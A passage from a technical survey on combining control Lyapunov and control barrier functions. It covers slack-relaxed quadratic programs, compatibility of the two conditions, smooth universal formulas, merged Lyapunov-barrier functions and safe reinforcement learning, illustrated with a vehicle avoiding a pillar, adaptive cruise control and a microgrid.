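The penalty weight does not appear. At $(3,4)$, beside the pillar, suppose the policy outputs $(-1.5,-2)$, which points straight at the bay. The clearance is 3 m, so the vehicle may approach the pillar at no more than 1.5 m/s, and the program returns $(-1.5,-1.5)$. This slows the approach to the pillar and leaves the velocity along its surface unchanged.

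**Both constraints active.** The correction now combines a push down the slope of $V$ with a push away from the pillar:

$$u=\pi-\lambda_1L_gV^\top+\lambda_2L_gh^\top,\qquad \delta=\lambda_1/p .$$

The multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ solve two linear equations, which state that both inequalities hold with equality:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1/p+\|L_gV\|^2&-L_gV\,L_gh^\top\\-L_gV\,L_gh^\top&\|L_gh\|^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_1\\\lambda_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}F\\-H\end{pmatrix}.$$

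In this case the vehicle can steer around the pillar. At $(4.6,1.2)$ it has 1 m of clearance, and the pillar partly blocks its way. A policy output of $(-2,-0.5)$ would bring it too close. With $p=1$ the program returns $(-1.60,\,0.64)$, which turns the vehicle outwards, past the pillar. The slack is only 0.24, so $V$ falls at 6.8 per second instead of the required 7.0.

The program cannot do this at $(5,0)$, because the bay lies directly behind the pillar and $L_gV$ and $L_gh$ point in the same direction. A policy output of $(-2,0)$ becomes $(-1,0)$, with a slack of 4, and $V$ falls at half the required rate. Sideways motion would not lower $V$ at that instant, so the program adds none. Every value of $p$ gives the same input here.

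### What the proof covers

If $h$ is a valid CBF and the inputs have no limits, the joint program is feasible at every state. By definition, some input satisfies the CBF inequality, and $\delta$ can be chosen so that the same input satisfies the relaxed CLF inequality. With input limits or a second barrier, the program can become infeasible because there may be no input that satisfies all the hard constraints.

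The invariance theorem requires a locally Lipschitz control law, which feasibility alone does not ensure. Near any state, the inputs at two states must differ by at most some constant times the distance between the states. The equations of motion then have exactly one solution from each starting point, at least for some time. Ames and colleagues prove that the joint program gives a locally Lipschitz control law when $L_gh$ never vanishes and $f$, $g$, the gradients of $V$ and $h$, and the terms of the cost are all locally Lipschitz. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) proves it for barriers in the form used here, which are zero on the boundary of the safe set.

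The proof depends on the two equations for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ always having a unique solution. Their determinant is

$$\frac{\|L_gh\|^2}{p}+\|L_gV\|^2\|L_gh\|^2-\left(L_gV\,L_gh^\top\right)^2 .$$

The sum of the last two terms is never negative, but it is zero wherever $L_gV$ and $L_gh$ are parallel, as on the axis behind the pillar. The first term comes from the slack and keeps the determinant positive there, so the formula for each case is locally Lipschitz. Where two cases meet, their formulas agree because the program has only one solution. Slack therefore keeps the program feasible and also prevents the input from jumping at states where the two conditions push it in exactly opposite directions.

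For the vehicle, $L_gh$ has length 1 everywhere except at the centre of the pillar, so the theorem applies throughout the safe set. The policy must also be locally Lipschitz. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are, but a policy that switches between a few fixed actions is not. If $L_gh$ vanishes somewhere, Tan and Dimarogonas note that the input may not be Lipschitz. For a car controlled by wheel force, $L_gh=0$ at every state if $h$ is the distance to the car ahead, because force affects the distance only through the speed. The barrier condition then does not restrict the force. A barrier that includes the speed avoids this.

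Under these conditions the safe set is forward invariant for any values of $p$ and $c$. The safety argument does not require $V$ to be a CLF, so with a poorly guessed $V$, or a trained one that is wrong in places, the vehicle may wander but will not hit the pillar. The guarantee also survives retraining the policy, as long as the new policy is locally Lipschitz. One team can therefore certify the barrier once while others keep changing the policy and the convergence condition.

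Nobody has a matching proof of convergence for the joint program in general. Near a barrier, the slack can be large enough to let $V$ stay constant. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the system may not reach its goal. A vehicle that starts at $(9,0)$ with a policy that never steers sideways slows to a halt in front of the pillar, at what the literature calls an undesired equilibrium.

### Cruise control behind a slower car

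Ames and colleagues tested the joint program on adaptive cruise control, a task in which the two aims conflict in everyday traffic. The driver wants to travel at 22 m/s, about 79 km/h. The target is a set rather than a point, because it contains every state in which the car does 22 m/s, at any distance from the car ahead. The Lyapunov function is $V=(v-22)^2$, where $v$ is the car's speed. For safety the car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, a rule of thumb that drivers know as "half the speedometer". With $D$ for the distance in metres, the barrier is

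$$h=D-1.8\,v .$$

The input is the wheel force. The cost uses the force that cancels air drag and rolling resistance in place of a learned policy's output, which biases the program toward holding the car's speed.

In the simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car doing 10 m/s. It accelerates to 22 m/s and holds that speed until the gap becomes too short, then slows down and settles at the speed of the car in front. The headway never falls below 1.8 seconds.

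The ride would be unpleasant, however. Ames and colleagues set the comfort limit for both acceleration and braking at a quarter of gravitational acceleration, about 2.5 m/s². The simulated car exceeds this limit in both cases because this version of the program does not limit the wheel force.

The published parameters explain both violations. With $c=10$ and a speed 4 m/s below the target, the CLF condition requires an acceleration of $10\cdot4/2=20$ m/s², about twice gravitational acceleration. A penalty weight of 100 allows hardly any slack at that speed, so the program returns an acceleration close to 20 m/s².

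The barrier causes the braking. The constraint in this study uses $B=-\log\frac{h}{1+h}$, which grows without limit as $h$ approaches zero, and requires $dB/dt\le1/B$. If the car ahead keeps to 10 m/s, the constraint has no effect until about nine seconds into the run, when less than 2 m of margin remains. The car then has to lose 12 m/s of closing speed, and integrating the equations gives a peak deceleration of a little over 5 m/s², twice the comfort limit. The simulation therefore confirms the proof about headway, but it also shows that a controller can satisfy its safety condition while braking uncomfortably hard. Ames and colleagues responded by adding force limits, which require a different barrier.

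Once the car is following at 10 m/s, $V$ stays at 144 and the slack stays at $cV=1440$. The car never converges by the CLF's standard, but a driver wants this behavior.

### Choosing the penalty weight and the convergence rate

A smaller rate $c$ weakens the CLF condition. In the cruise control study, lowering $c$ from 10 to 1 would reduce the required initial acceleration from 20 to 2 m/s², which is within the comfort limit, but the speed error would take about seven seconds instead of less than one to shrink from 4 to 0.1 m/s.

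A lower $c$ also makes conflicts rarer. At $(5,0)$ in the yard, lowering $c$ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the required speed to 1 m/s, which the barrier permits. Changing the barrier condition to $\alpha(h)=h$ has a similar effect, since it raises the permitted speed to 1.5 m/s. Neither change helps at the point on the pillar's surface directly opposite the bay, where the CLF condition requires movement towards the bay for every positive $c$ and the barrier forbids it for every $\alpha$.

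The weight $p$ matters at states where the two conditions are compatible. Suppose some input $\hat u$ satisfies both without slack. The program could choose it, so the optimal cost cannot be higher than the cost of $\hat u$. Xu and colleagues use this comparison to bound the slack. With a policy in the cost, their bound becomes

$$|\delta|\le\frac{\|\hat u-\pi\|}{\sqrt p}.$$

At $(4.6,1.2)$, the nearest input that satisfies both conditions differs from the policy's output by 1.25 m/s, so the bound limits the slack to 1.25 for $p=1$ and 0.125 for $p=100$. If the two conditions conflict, no such input $\hat u$ exists and the bound does not apply.

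A very large $p$ is a poor choice because it can make the input change sharply over a short distance. Suppose a vehicle is at $(5,0.04)$, 4 cm to one side of the axis, and the policy output is $(-2,0)$. Sideways movement lowers $V$ very slightly, so the program can reduce the slack with a large sideways speed. With $p=100$ that speed is about 20 m/s, although it is zero on the axis. With $p=1$ the sideways speed peaks at about 2 m/s, some 40 cm from the axis. The input is Lipschitz in both cases, but the constant grows with $p$, and a controller that updates at intervals may swerve or shake. *Control Lyapunov Functions for Compliant Hybrid Zero Dynamic Walking* reports a related problem, in which a cost that conflicts with the CLF inequality makes the controller chatter. A learned policy that keeps steering away from the target creates such a cost.

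A sensible procedure is to choose $c$ first, from the accelerations that the machine and its passengers can tolerate, and then to raise $p$ only until the system ends up close enough to its target. The effect of a given $p$ depends on the scale of $V$. Doubling $V$ doubles the slack in the CLF inequality, so $p$ must be divided by four to have the same effect.

### Correcting an energy manager's commands

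Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch*, apply the scheme to a microgrid, a small local power network. A program called the energy manager decides how much power each unit should deliver, increasingly using learning-based methods. The units take time to carry out even a sound plan. In the simulated network, a supercapacitor, which stores little energy but releases it quickly, responds within about 0.2 seconds, a battery takes about a second and a generator about five. While they adjust, the power in the network does not balance, and the voltage drifts from its normal 3,000 volts.

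The controller treats the energy manager as a black box. Every 0.1 seconds it takes the manager's commands and finds the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints. The hard constraints keep the voltage within its limits and the supercapacitor's charge between 10 and 95 per cent. Conditions with slack pull the voltage back to 3,000 volts and the charge back to 50 per cent. Slack in the voltage condition has a weight of $10^6$ and slack in the charge condition a weight of $10^3$, so the controller relaxes the charge condition first. Another large weight penalizes disconnecting customers.

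A command changes a unit's power after a delay, and the power then changes the voltage. The commands therefore have no immediate effect on the rate at which the voltage changes, and an ordinary CBF would not restrict them. Zhou and Zhu use a high-order CBF, which applies the barrier condition twice to restrict the second derivative, which the commands affect directly. The convergence conditions also act on the second derivative, requiring each error to shrink like a damped oscillation, up to the slack.

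Four simulated stress tests lasted 15 seconds each:

- a severe shortage of power,
- a sudden change from shortage to surplus,
- swings in renewable power of more than half the rated output within two seconds,
- a nearly empty supercapacitor combined with a command to keep discharging it.

Without correction, the voltage left its permitted range within 0.2 seconds in all four tests. With correction, it stayed within about 2 per cent of 3,000 volts, and the optimization problem always had a solution. In the first test, the supercapacitor supplied energy during the shortage and then recharged towards 50 per cent. The charge condition was relaxed while the network needed the energy and took effect again afterwards, as intended. In the last test, the controller overrode the dangerous command and shifted the burden to other units.

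The Lipschitz theorem does not cover this controller, because the power limits are hard constraints and the voltage barrier contains a cube root, whose slope is infinite at zero. The controller also updates only every 0.1 seconds, which is slow for a voltage that can leave its range in 0.2 seconds. The evidence for safety is the simulations, which compare the controller only with applying no correction. They do not show how much the convergence conditions add to the barriers, or whether a simpler safeguard would have done as well.

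### Why something has to give way

The proponents' main argument is that, without slack, the program has no solution when the two inequalities conflict. For a car on cruise control, this would happen just as it closes in on a slower car. The brakes still need a command at that moment, and it would have to come from a fallback that is outside the program and not covered by the proof. Ames and colleagues contrast their program with a 2014 method that combines both aims in a single feedback law, and point out that the method applies only when the car can meet both.

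No choice of $V$ or $h$ would let a car hold 22 m/s behind another doing 10, so some rule must determine which aim gives way. Putting slack in the CLF inequality gives safety priority in advance, as most people would choose, since a late arrival does less harm than a collision. The controller also needs no separate rule for resuming speed, because when the car ahead speeds up or leaves the lane, the barrier stops restricting the force and the same program accelerates the car back to 22 m/s. The argument is weaker for a fixed obstacle. The pillar in the yard never moves, and a vehicle that stops in front of it can remain there indefinitely even though there is a clear way round.

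## The view that safety and convergence must hold together, without slack

A vehicle that has stopped in front of the pillar satisfies every hard constraint of the joint program, but it never parks. Critics of slack blame the program itself, because the proof of convergence needs $V$ to fall at every instant and slack waives that requirement. Wang, Margellos and Papachristodoulou (2024), in *Safe and Stable Filter Design Using a Relaxed Compatibility Control Barrier–Lyapunov Condition*, note that the relaxed program does not guarantee stability even close to the target. The scalar system that settled at $\pm1/\sqrt p$ is an example. Wang and Krstić (2026), in *Universal Formula Families for Safe Stabilization of Single-Input Nonlinear Systems*, argue that the central issue is whether one input satisfies both inequalities at each state, which has little to do with optimisation. A program with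 slack returns an answer whether or not such an input exists.

If such an input always exists, the designer can delete $\delta$. The program then returns the input closest to $\pi(x)$ among those that satisfy both inequalities. If the resulting feedback is locally Lipschitz, then $V(t)\le V_0e^{-ct}$ and $h$ stays non-negative, whatever the network outputs. The program with a quadratic slack penalty does not guarantee both, even when $V$ and $h$ never conflict, because a policy that steers away from the target still causes some slack.

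We can get this guarantee either by designing $V$ and $h$ so that their inequalities never conflict or by merging the two functions into one.

### When the two inequalities conflict

A CLF and a CBF are compatible on a set of states if, at every state in the set, one admissible input satisfies both inequalities without slack. They are strictly compatible if some input satisfies both with room to spare. For one CLF, one CBF and unlimited inputs, a short calculation finds every conflict. Write

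$$F_V=L_fV+cV,\qquad F_h=L_fh+\alpha(h),$$

so that the two conditions are $F_V+L_gV\,u\le0$ and $F_h+L_gh\,u\ge0$, and assume that some input satisfies each of them on its own.

If $L_gV=0$, the CLF condition does not depend on the input and must already hold, so any input that satisfies the CBF condition will do. The same holds with the roles exchanged if $L_gh=0$. If $L_gV$ and $L_gh$ lie along different lines, the boundaries of the permitted half-planes cross, so the half-planes overlap. If they point in opposite directions, any input that lowers $V$ also raises $h$, and a large enough one satisfies both conditions.

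That leaves $L_gV=k\,L_gh$ with $k>0$, where every input that pushes $V$ down pushes $h$ down too. With $s=L_gh\,u$, the conditions become $s\le-F_V/k$ and $s\ge-F_h$. No $s$ satisfies both exactly when

$$F_V>k\,F_h .$$

At $(5,0)$ in the yard, $k=8$, $F_V=12$ and $F_h=1$, so the conditions conflict because $F_V$ is greater than $kF_h=8$. At $(9,0)$, $k=16$, $F_V=40$ and $F_h=3$, so they do not conflict because $F_V$ is less than $kF_h=48$. Along the axis, the conditions conflict from the pillar's surface at $(4,0)$ out to $(7,0)$, and nowhere else in the yard.

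Safety and convergence are also hard to satisfy together at states beside the three-metre line. At a point 4 cm to one side of $(5,0)$, the two half-planes overlap only at sideways speeds of about 42 m/s or more, and halving the offset doubles that speed. On the other side of the axis, the vehicle would have to swerve the other way. A lower $c$ or a steeper $\alpha$ only shortens the line, and for a bounded obstacle some conflict remains whatever $V$ the designer chooses.

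When a machine has a single input, $L_gV$ and $L_gh$ are scalars, so they always lie along the same line, and conflicts can fill whole regions of the state space. Wang and Krstić prove that the strict version of the test is necessary and sufficient in this case.

### Explicit formulas for a compatible pair

Removing the slack also removes the term $\|L_gh\|^2/p$, which kept the determinant in the joint program positive, so the Lipschitz proof no longer applies. Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, recall Robinson's example of a quadratic program with four inputs and four constraints. It has exactly one solution at every state, but near the origin one component of that solution is $x_2/x_1$. The slope of this component with respect to $x_2$ is $1/x_1$, which grows without limit as $x_1$ approaches zero, so the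 feedback is not Lipschitz.

Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2026) state a generalisation of Artstein's theorem in *Construction of Universal Safe Stabilizing Formulas with Weighted Centroid Methodology*. If the constraints are continuous and strictly compatible, and the admissible inputs form a convex set at each state, then some infinitely differentiable feedback law satisfies all the constraints. Such proofs use the fact that an input satisfying the constraints with room to spare at one state also satisfies them at nearby states. A smooth weighted average of these local choices gives a feedback law over the whole region, and convexity keeps the average admissible. Like Artstein's original theorem, this one gives no formula for the feedback law.

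In 2019 Ong and Cortés proposed a formula based on centroids. The centroid of a convex set always lies inside it, so a controller can use

$$u(x)=\frac{\int_{U(x)}u\,w(u)\,du}{\int_{U(x)}w(u)\,du},$$

where $U(x)$ is the set of inputs that satisfy both inequalities and $w$ is a positive weight. With a Gaussian weight, this is the mean of a normal distribution cut off at the constraints.

A designer can include a learned policy by centring the Gaussian on the policy's output. At $(9,0)$ the constraints allow $-3\le u_1\le-2.5$. Suppose the policy outputs $-2.6$, which the quadratic program would leave unchanged. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m/s gives $-2.75$, close to the middle of the interval, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s gives $-2.63$. The centroid formula therefore alters even acceptable outputs slightly, but it makes the input change smoothly with the state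 and keeps it some distance from both constraints.

Ong and colleagues extend the method to other weights and show that it includes Sontag's formula as a special case. For a single inequality $a+bu\le0$ with one input, substituting $u=bv$ gives $v\le d$, where $d=-a/b^2$. With the weight $(v^2+1)^{-3/2}$, both integrals in the centroid have closed forms, and the centroid is $d-\sqrt{d^2+1}$. Multiplying by $b$ to recover $u$ gives Sontag's formula.

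In their quadrotor simulation, the kinks in an ordinary safety filter's commands repeatedly disturbed the aircraft's inner control loops, and the smooth formula avoided this. In experiments on a small real quadrotor, the distance from the constraints also left a margin for tracking errors.

Wang and Krstić object that the centroid formula requires two integrals, and they replace it with simple algebra for systems with one input. They first apply Sontag's formula to each inequality separately. If the two inequalities require inputs in the same direction, the controller uses the stronger input. If they require opposite directions, the admissible inputs form an interval, and one version of the controller uses its midpoint, switching to one of the Sontag inputs when that input has the same sign as the midpoint and is smaller. For a vehicle that can only drive along the axis, this version gives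 $-2.75$ m/s at $(9,0)$. Another version blends inputs near the two ends of the interval using any smooth non-decreasing function between 0 and 1. Each choice of this function gives a different controller.

Where the inequalities conflict, these controllers prioritize safety by using the input at which the CBF condition holds with equality. Wang and Krstić prove that the interior of the safe set stays forward invariant and that the target is still asymptotically stable from nearby states. At $(5,0)$ the fallback gives $-1$ m/s, the same as the joint program with slack gives for a policy that drives at 2 m/s. For a vehicle confined to the axis, the inequalities conflict all the way to the pillar, so it gets stuck there with or without slack. The fallback helps only if the system moves out of the conflict region.

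Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, handle any number of inequalities $a_i+b_i^\top u<0$. Their controller minimises

$$J(u)=\sum_i\frac{\|b_i\|^2+\|u\|^2}{-2\,(a_i+b_i^\top u)} .$$

Each term grows without limit as $u$ approaches its constraint, which keeps the minimiser strictly inside the admissible set. The function is strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser, which varies smoothly with the coefficients. With one inequality and one input, setting the derivative to zero gives Sontag's formula again.

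With more inequalities, the minimiser has no closed form, so Mestres and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it. The network takes only the coefficients $a_i$ and $b_i$, so it works for any machine with the same number of inputs and inequalities, however many state variables the machine has. Its output may violate a constraint slightly. Special architectures prevent this, but then smoothness is no longer guaranteed. Alternatively, a numerical optimiser can start from the network's output.

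### Searching for compatible pairs

All these formulas need a compatible pair $V$ and $h$. Most designers build the two separately, with no guarantee that they are compatible. In *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead search for both together, taking input limits into account.

They start from Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities. A system $\Lambda u\le\xi$ has no solution exactly when some vector $z$ with non-negative entries satisfies $z^\top\Lambda=0$ and $\xi^\top z=-1$. For one CLF and one CBF without input limits, the first equation requires $L_gV=kL_gh$ for some $k>0$, and the second reduces to $F_V>kF_h$. These two conditions are the test derived above. Motor limits add rows to $\Lambda$ and $\xi$.

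We still have to prove that no such $z$ exists at any state in the region $\{h\ge0,\ V\le1\}$. If the dynamics, $V$ and $h$ are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can do this. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and convex optimisation can search for such a decomposition. Dai and colleagues search for polynomials whose combination would contradict the existence of $z$. A successful search proves compatibility, but a failed one does not disprove it, because they limit the degrees of these polynomials to keep the computation manageable.

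The search for a good pair begins with a small compatible region and alternates between two steps. The first step fixes $V$ and $h$ and computes the proof. The second keeps part of the proof fixed and adjusts $V$ and $h$ so that the region covers more states from a list of desired starting states. If the first pair is compatible, every later pair is too.

On a small test system with one input between $-1$ and 1, the region grew from a small ellipsoid until it almost touched the obstacle and the states where the two conditions conflict. Each step took less than a tenth of a second. When Dai and colleagues designed the two functions separately with an earlier method, the supposedly safe and convergent region contained states where no input satisfied both inequalities, so a program without slack would have failed there.

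Their larger example is a quadrotor with 13 state variables that must reach a goal without touching the ground half a metre below. Before the flight, computing the proof took 213 seconds and updating the functions took 149 seconds. In simulation the controller minimised thrust, so the quadrotor sank, levelled off as the barrier condition took effect, and then rose to its goal. $V$ converged to zero and $h$ stayed positive from every starting state shown.

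The earlier paper *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) proves compatibility by constructing a controller that satisfies both conditions. Dai and colleagues point out that such methods restrict the controller to polynomials or ratios of polynomials, so they can miss compatible pairs that require a more complicated controller. Wang, Margellos and Papachristodoulou weaken the requirement. Under what they call relaxed compatibility, their quadratic program is feasible and locally Lipschitz, makes the target locally stable, and has no undesired equilibrium inside the certified set. The result does not rule out undesired equilibria on the boundary, where the vehicle behind the pillar comes to rest.

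### A chain of ellipsoids

The pillar causes trouble because the region around it is not convex. Compatibility is much easier to achieve in a convex region, and *Provably Safe Control of Lagrangian Systems in Obstacle-Scattered Environments*, by Barbosa, Lindemann and colleagues, bases a navigation method on this. A path planner supplies a list of positions from the start to the goal, and the designer encloses each consecutive pair in an obstacle-free ellipsoid. The machine stays inside the current ellipsoid while heading for the next position, which also lies in the next ellipsoid. Each ellipsoid is therefore a safe set, and its overlap with the next one is a target.

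In the yard, one ellipse can contain the start at $(9,0)$ and a waypoint at $(3,4)$, and another can contain the waypoint and the centre of the bay, with both clear of the pillar. The compatibility test explains why this helps. Let

$$h(x)=1-(x-x_0)^\top A\,(x-x_0)$$

describe an ellipse with centre $x_0$, and let $V$ be the squared distance to a waypoint inside it. A conflict requires $L_gV=k\,L_gh$ with $k>0$, so $h$ must start to fall as the vehicle sets off straight towards the waypoint. Because $h$ is concave, it then keeps falling along the whole line, and its value at the vehicle must be higher than at the waypoint. A conflict is therefore possible only well inside the ellipse, where the barrier permits a definite approach speed. A small enough $c$ or a steep enough $\alpha$ removes it altogether.

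Barbosa and colleagues prove a version of this for machines whose inputs are forces, with as many independent inputs as directions of motion. For such machines $h$ alone does not restrict the input, so they use a high-order CBF, as the microgrid controller does, and impose a barrier condition on

$$h'(p,v)=\frac{\partial h}{\partial p}\,v+\alpha(h(p)),$$

where $p$ is the position and $v$ the velocity. Keeping $h'$ non-negative limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of the ellipsoid. Their $V$ is quadratic in the position error and the velocity. They show that a suitable choice of the two barrier functions' rates and of the required decrease in $V$ makes the quadratic program feasible without slack at every state along the way.

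The controller switches to the next ellipsoid once the machine's position and velocity satisfy that ellipsoid's pair of safety conditions. If two ellipsoids overlap in more than one point, there are states that allow the switch, since a machine at rest in the overlap satisfies both velocity conditions. The CLF brings the machine close enough to rest at the waypoint to switch in finite time.

In one simulation, a machine with damping and coupled inputs crossed an office-like floor with walls and two obstacles. In another, a three-dimensional system passed through holes in two walls and over a box. Its path differed across several barrier settings but stayed inside the ellipsoids in each. Barbosa and colleagues placed the waypoints and ellipsoids by hand, and they leave moving obstacles and limits on force and speed to future work. Their proof assumes that the controller is Lipschitz continuous.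 Their program minimises effort, but a learned policy could replace that objective without affecting feasibility, which depends only on the constraints.

### Merging the two functions into one

A designer can also avoid two competing inequalities by writing only one. In 2016 Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed a control Lyapunov-barrier function (CLBF) of the form

$$W=V+\lambda B+\kappa,$$

where $B$ is positive in the dangerous region and negative away from it. A large enough $\lambda$ makes $W$ positive throughout the dangerous region, and the constant $\kappa$ shifts it so that $W$ is negative at the permitted starting states. If the input always makes $W$ fall, the system cannot cross from negative to positive values, and it also approaches the minimum of $W$ at the target. Sontag's formula, applied to $W$, supplies the input.

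However, adding the functions does not remove the conflict. In the yard, take $B=-h$ and $\lambda=8$. At $(5,0)$ the slopes of $V$ and $8h$ are equal, so $W$ has zero slope in every direction, and neither the wheels nor the slope of the yard can make $W$ fall. In 2020 Braun and Kellett showed that some of the assumptions behind the original construction cannot hold as stated. Zinage and Bakolas conclude that no CLBF exists under those assumptions, so the claimed convergence does not follow.

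Wang and Krstić (2026), in *Construction of Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions from CLF–CBF Pairs*, put the construction on a firmer footing. They consider functions $W=F(V,h)$ that increase with $V$ and do not increase with $h$. Differentiating gives

$$L_gW=F_v\,(L_gV-\kappa\,L_gh),\qquad \kappa=-\frac{F_s}{F_v},$$

where $F_v$ and $F_s$ are the derivatives of $F$ with respect to its first and second arguments, and $\kappa$ is now a weight that may vary with $V$ and $h$. The same formula with $L_f$ in place of $L_g$ holds for the drift. At states where $L_gV=\kappa L_gh$, the input has no effect on $W$, and the drift must lower it. Because $\kappa$ depends only on the values of $V$ and $h$, one value has to work at every state that shares those two values.

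The function $W$ must also grow without limit at the edge of the safe set, so that a trajectory along which $W$ never rises can never reach the edge. This requirement rules out some otherwise acceptable weights, such as one that grows like $1/\sqrt h$ near the edge, because $W$ then stays finite there. A weight that grows like $1/h$ can produce the necessary barrier.

A compatible pair supplies a suitable weight directly. Suppose $\alpha(h)=bh$ for some $b>0$, $h$ has an upper bound, and $V$ is a CLF on the whole state space. For any $q$ between 0 and $c$, set

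$$W=V\left(\frac{h(0)}{h}\right)^{q/b},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \kappa=\frac{qV}{bh}.$$

Let $\hat u$ be an input that satisfies both inequalities. At a state where $L_gV=\kappa L_gh$, the terms in $\hat u$ cancel, and

$$L_fV-\kappa L_fh=(L_fV+L_gV\,\hat u)-\kappa\,(L_fh+L_gh\,\hat u)\le-cV+\kappa\,bh=-(c-q)V .$$

This is negative away from the target, as required.

One of Wang and Krstić's examples becomes, after a change of coordinates,

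$$\frac{dz}{dt}=y+u,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=u,$$

with $V=\tfrac12(z^2+y^2)$ and $h=1-z^2$. The state must converge to the origin without leaving the strip $|z|\le1$. For $c=1$ and $\alpha(h)=h$, the pair is compatible. If $z$ and $z+y$ have the same sign, a strong push against that sign lowers $V$ and raises $h$. Otherwise $|y|$ is at least as large as $|z|$, and the input $u=-y$ holds $z$ and $h$ constant while $V$ falls at the rate $y^2$, which is at least $V$. With $q=\tfrac12$, the construction gives

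$$W=\frac{z^2+y^2}{2\sqrt{1-z^2}} .$$

A feedback law based on $V$ alone is $u=-0.3(z+y)$. From the starting state $z=0.776$, $y=1.2$, it brings the system to the origin but lets $z$ climb to about 1.13 on the way, outside the strip. The law based on $W$ is

$$u=-0.3\,(p+y),\qquad p=z\left(1+\frac{V}{h}\right).$$

Under this law, $dW/dt$ is proportional to $py-0.3(p+y)^2$. Since $py$ is at most a quarter of $(p+y)^2$, $W$ decreases everywhere except at the origin. $W$ starts at 1.62, so $|z|$ can never exceed 0.96. In the actual motion, $z$ rises only slightly above its starting value before decreasing.

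The unsafe region in this example consists of two half-planes, which extend to infinity. The construction would fail for the pillar because its first requirement is a compatible pair, and the pillar has none.

*A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, a strictly compatible pair exists exactly when a single smooth Lyapunov function certifies both safety and stability. Merging the pair therefore does not solve any problem that the pair could not, though it may simplify the controller. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) applies this connection by first proving strict compatibility on the exact safe set under input limits, then joining the two functions smoothly into a CLBF. In two examples, this method was less conservative than sum-of-squares designs.

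### Universal barrier functions

Zinage and Bakolas extend the idea of a single function to input limits and more complicated safety rules. Their universal barrier function treats each requirement as a number that must stay non-negative. The distance to an obstacle is one such number and the remaining motor capacity is another. Convergence becomes the number $-dV/dt-P(x)$, the amount by which $V$ falls faster than a required rate $P$. All requirements hold if the smallest number is non-negative. Because the minimum has kinks, they replace it with the smooth approximation

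$$-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_i e^{-\beta h_i}.$$

The approximation is never larger than the true minimum, so it is conservative. For $N$ requirements, it underestimates the minimum by at most $\ln N/\beta$. With two requirements and $\beta=10$, the error is at most 0.07.

A similar formula approximates the maximum and can express alternatives, such as "stay in this corridor or in that one". An ordinary program with one CBF constraint per corridor would require the machine to stay in both. The function depends on both the state and the input, so its rate of change includes the rate at which the input changes. That rate enters linearly even if the system is not control-affine, for example when the input enters the dynamics through a square or a sine. The computer can therefore solve a quadratic program for how fast to change the input.

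Zinage and Bakolas prove that this program is feasible if a universal barrier function exists, and that one exists under conditions they describe as mild. These require, among other things, that some controller is both safe and stabilising and that the unsafe region extends to infinity. A pillar in open space does not meet the second requirement when the only constraints are on the state.

The smoothing also causes a problem at the target, where $dV/dt$ and $P$ are both zero. The true minimum there is zero, but its approximation is slightly negative. Keeping the approximation non-negative would force $V$ to keep falling at no less than some fixed rate, which is impossible once $V$ is close to zero. A designer with a target set can stop enforcing the condition inside it, but exact convergence to a point needs a different condition near that point.

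### How much of the safe set a pair covers

A proof without slack holds only on the region where the designer has established compatibility, and the system must not leave that region. Designers usually choose the part of the safe set where $V$ stays below some level. In the yard, any such region that reaches 4 m or more from the centre of the bay touches the line of conflict behind the pillar. The original $V$ and $h$ therefore give a guarantee only for starting positions less than 4 m from the centre, which excludes the vehicle at $(9,0)$. Two ellipses cover one route from $(9,0)$, but other starting positions need their own ellipses.

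Better functions are hard to find. Dai and colleagues note that a single polynomial needs a very high degree to describe a safe region with a complicated shape, which makes the optimisation large and numerically unreliable. Their quadrotor computation took minutes even though the only obstacle was flat ground. Other researchers train neural networks to find CLBFs, which removes the restriction to polynomials, but the result must still be verified. *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) uses a partial differential equation to describe the largest region that a CLBF could cover, but this result also assumes compatibility.

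Sometimes the designer has to change the goal. For the car on cruise control, a compatible design would need a target that depends on the traffic, such as the speed of the car ahead whenever the gap is short. The driver gets much the same ride as with slack, but the designer has to anticipate the conflict and write the rule for resolving it.

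## The view that the policy should be trained to meet both conditions

Compatible functions are hard to find, and a designer can hardly write a rule for every conflict. Reinforcement learning could help, because policies are already evaluated over whole runs during training. Some researchers build the Lyapunov and barrier conditions into training so that the policy needs little or no correction in operation.

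A run-time correction uses only the present state. The vehicle halts in front of the pillar because the quadratic program has no term for the later benefit of a detour. Du, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, saw the same failure in simulation, where a quadrotor steered by a joint program towards a target behind a wall easily got stuck in front of the wall. A policy trained on an objective summed over the whole trip can learn to turn aside early.

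The correction can also interfere with learning. Suppose the vehicle trains with the joint program switched on. At $(5,0)$ the outputs $(-2,0)$ and $(-5,0)$ both become $(-1,0)$ and earn the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish the worse output from the better one. The training algorithm learns a false relation between output and outcome if it credits the reward to the network's own output. If it credits the executed input instead, its data describe a different policy from the one it is updating. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists biased gradients and harder credit assignment among the open problems of filtered policies.

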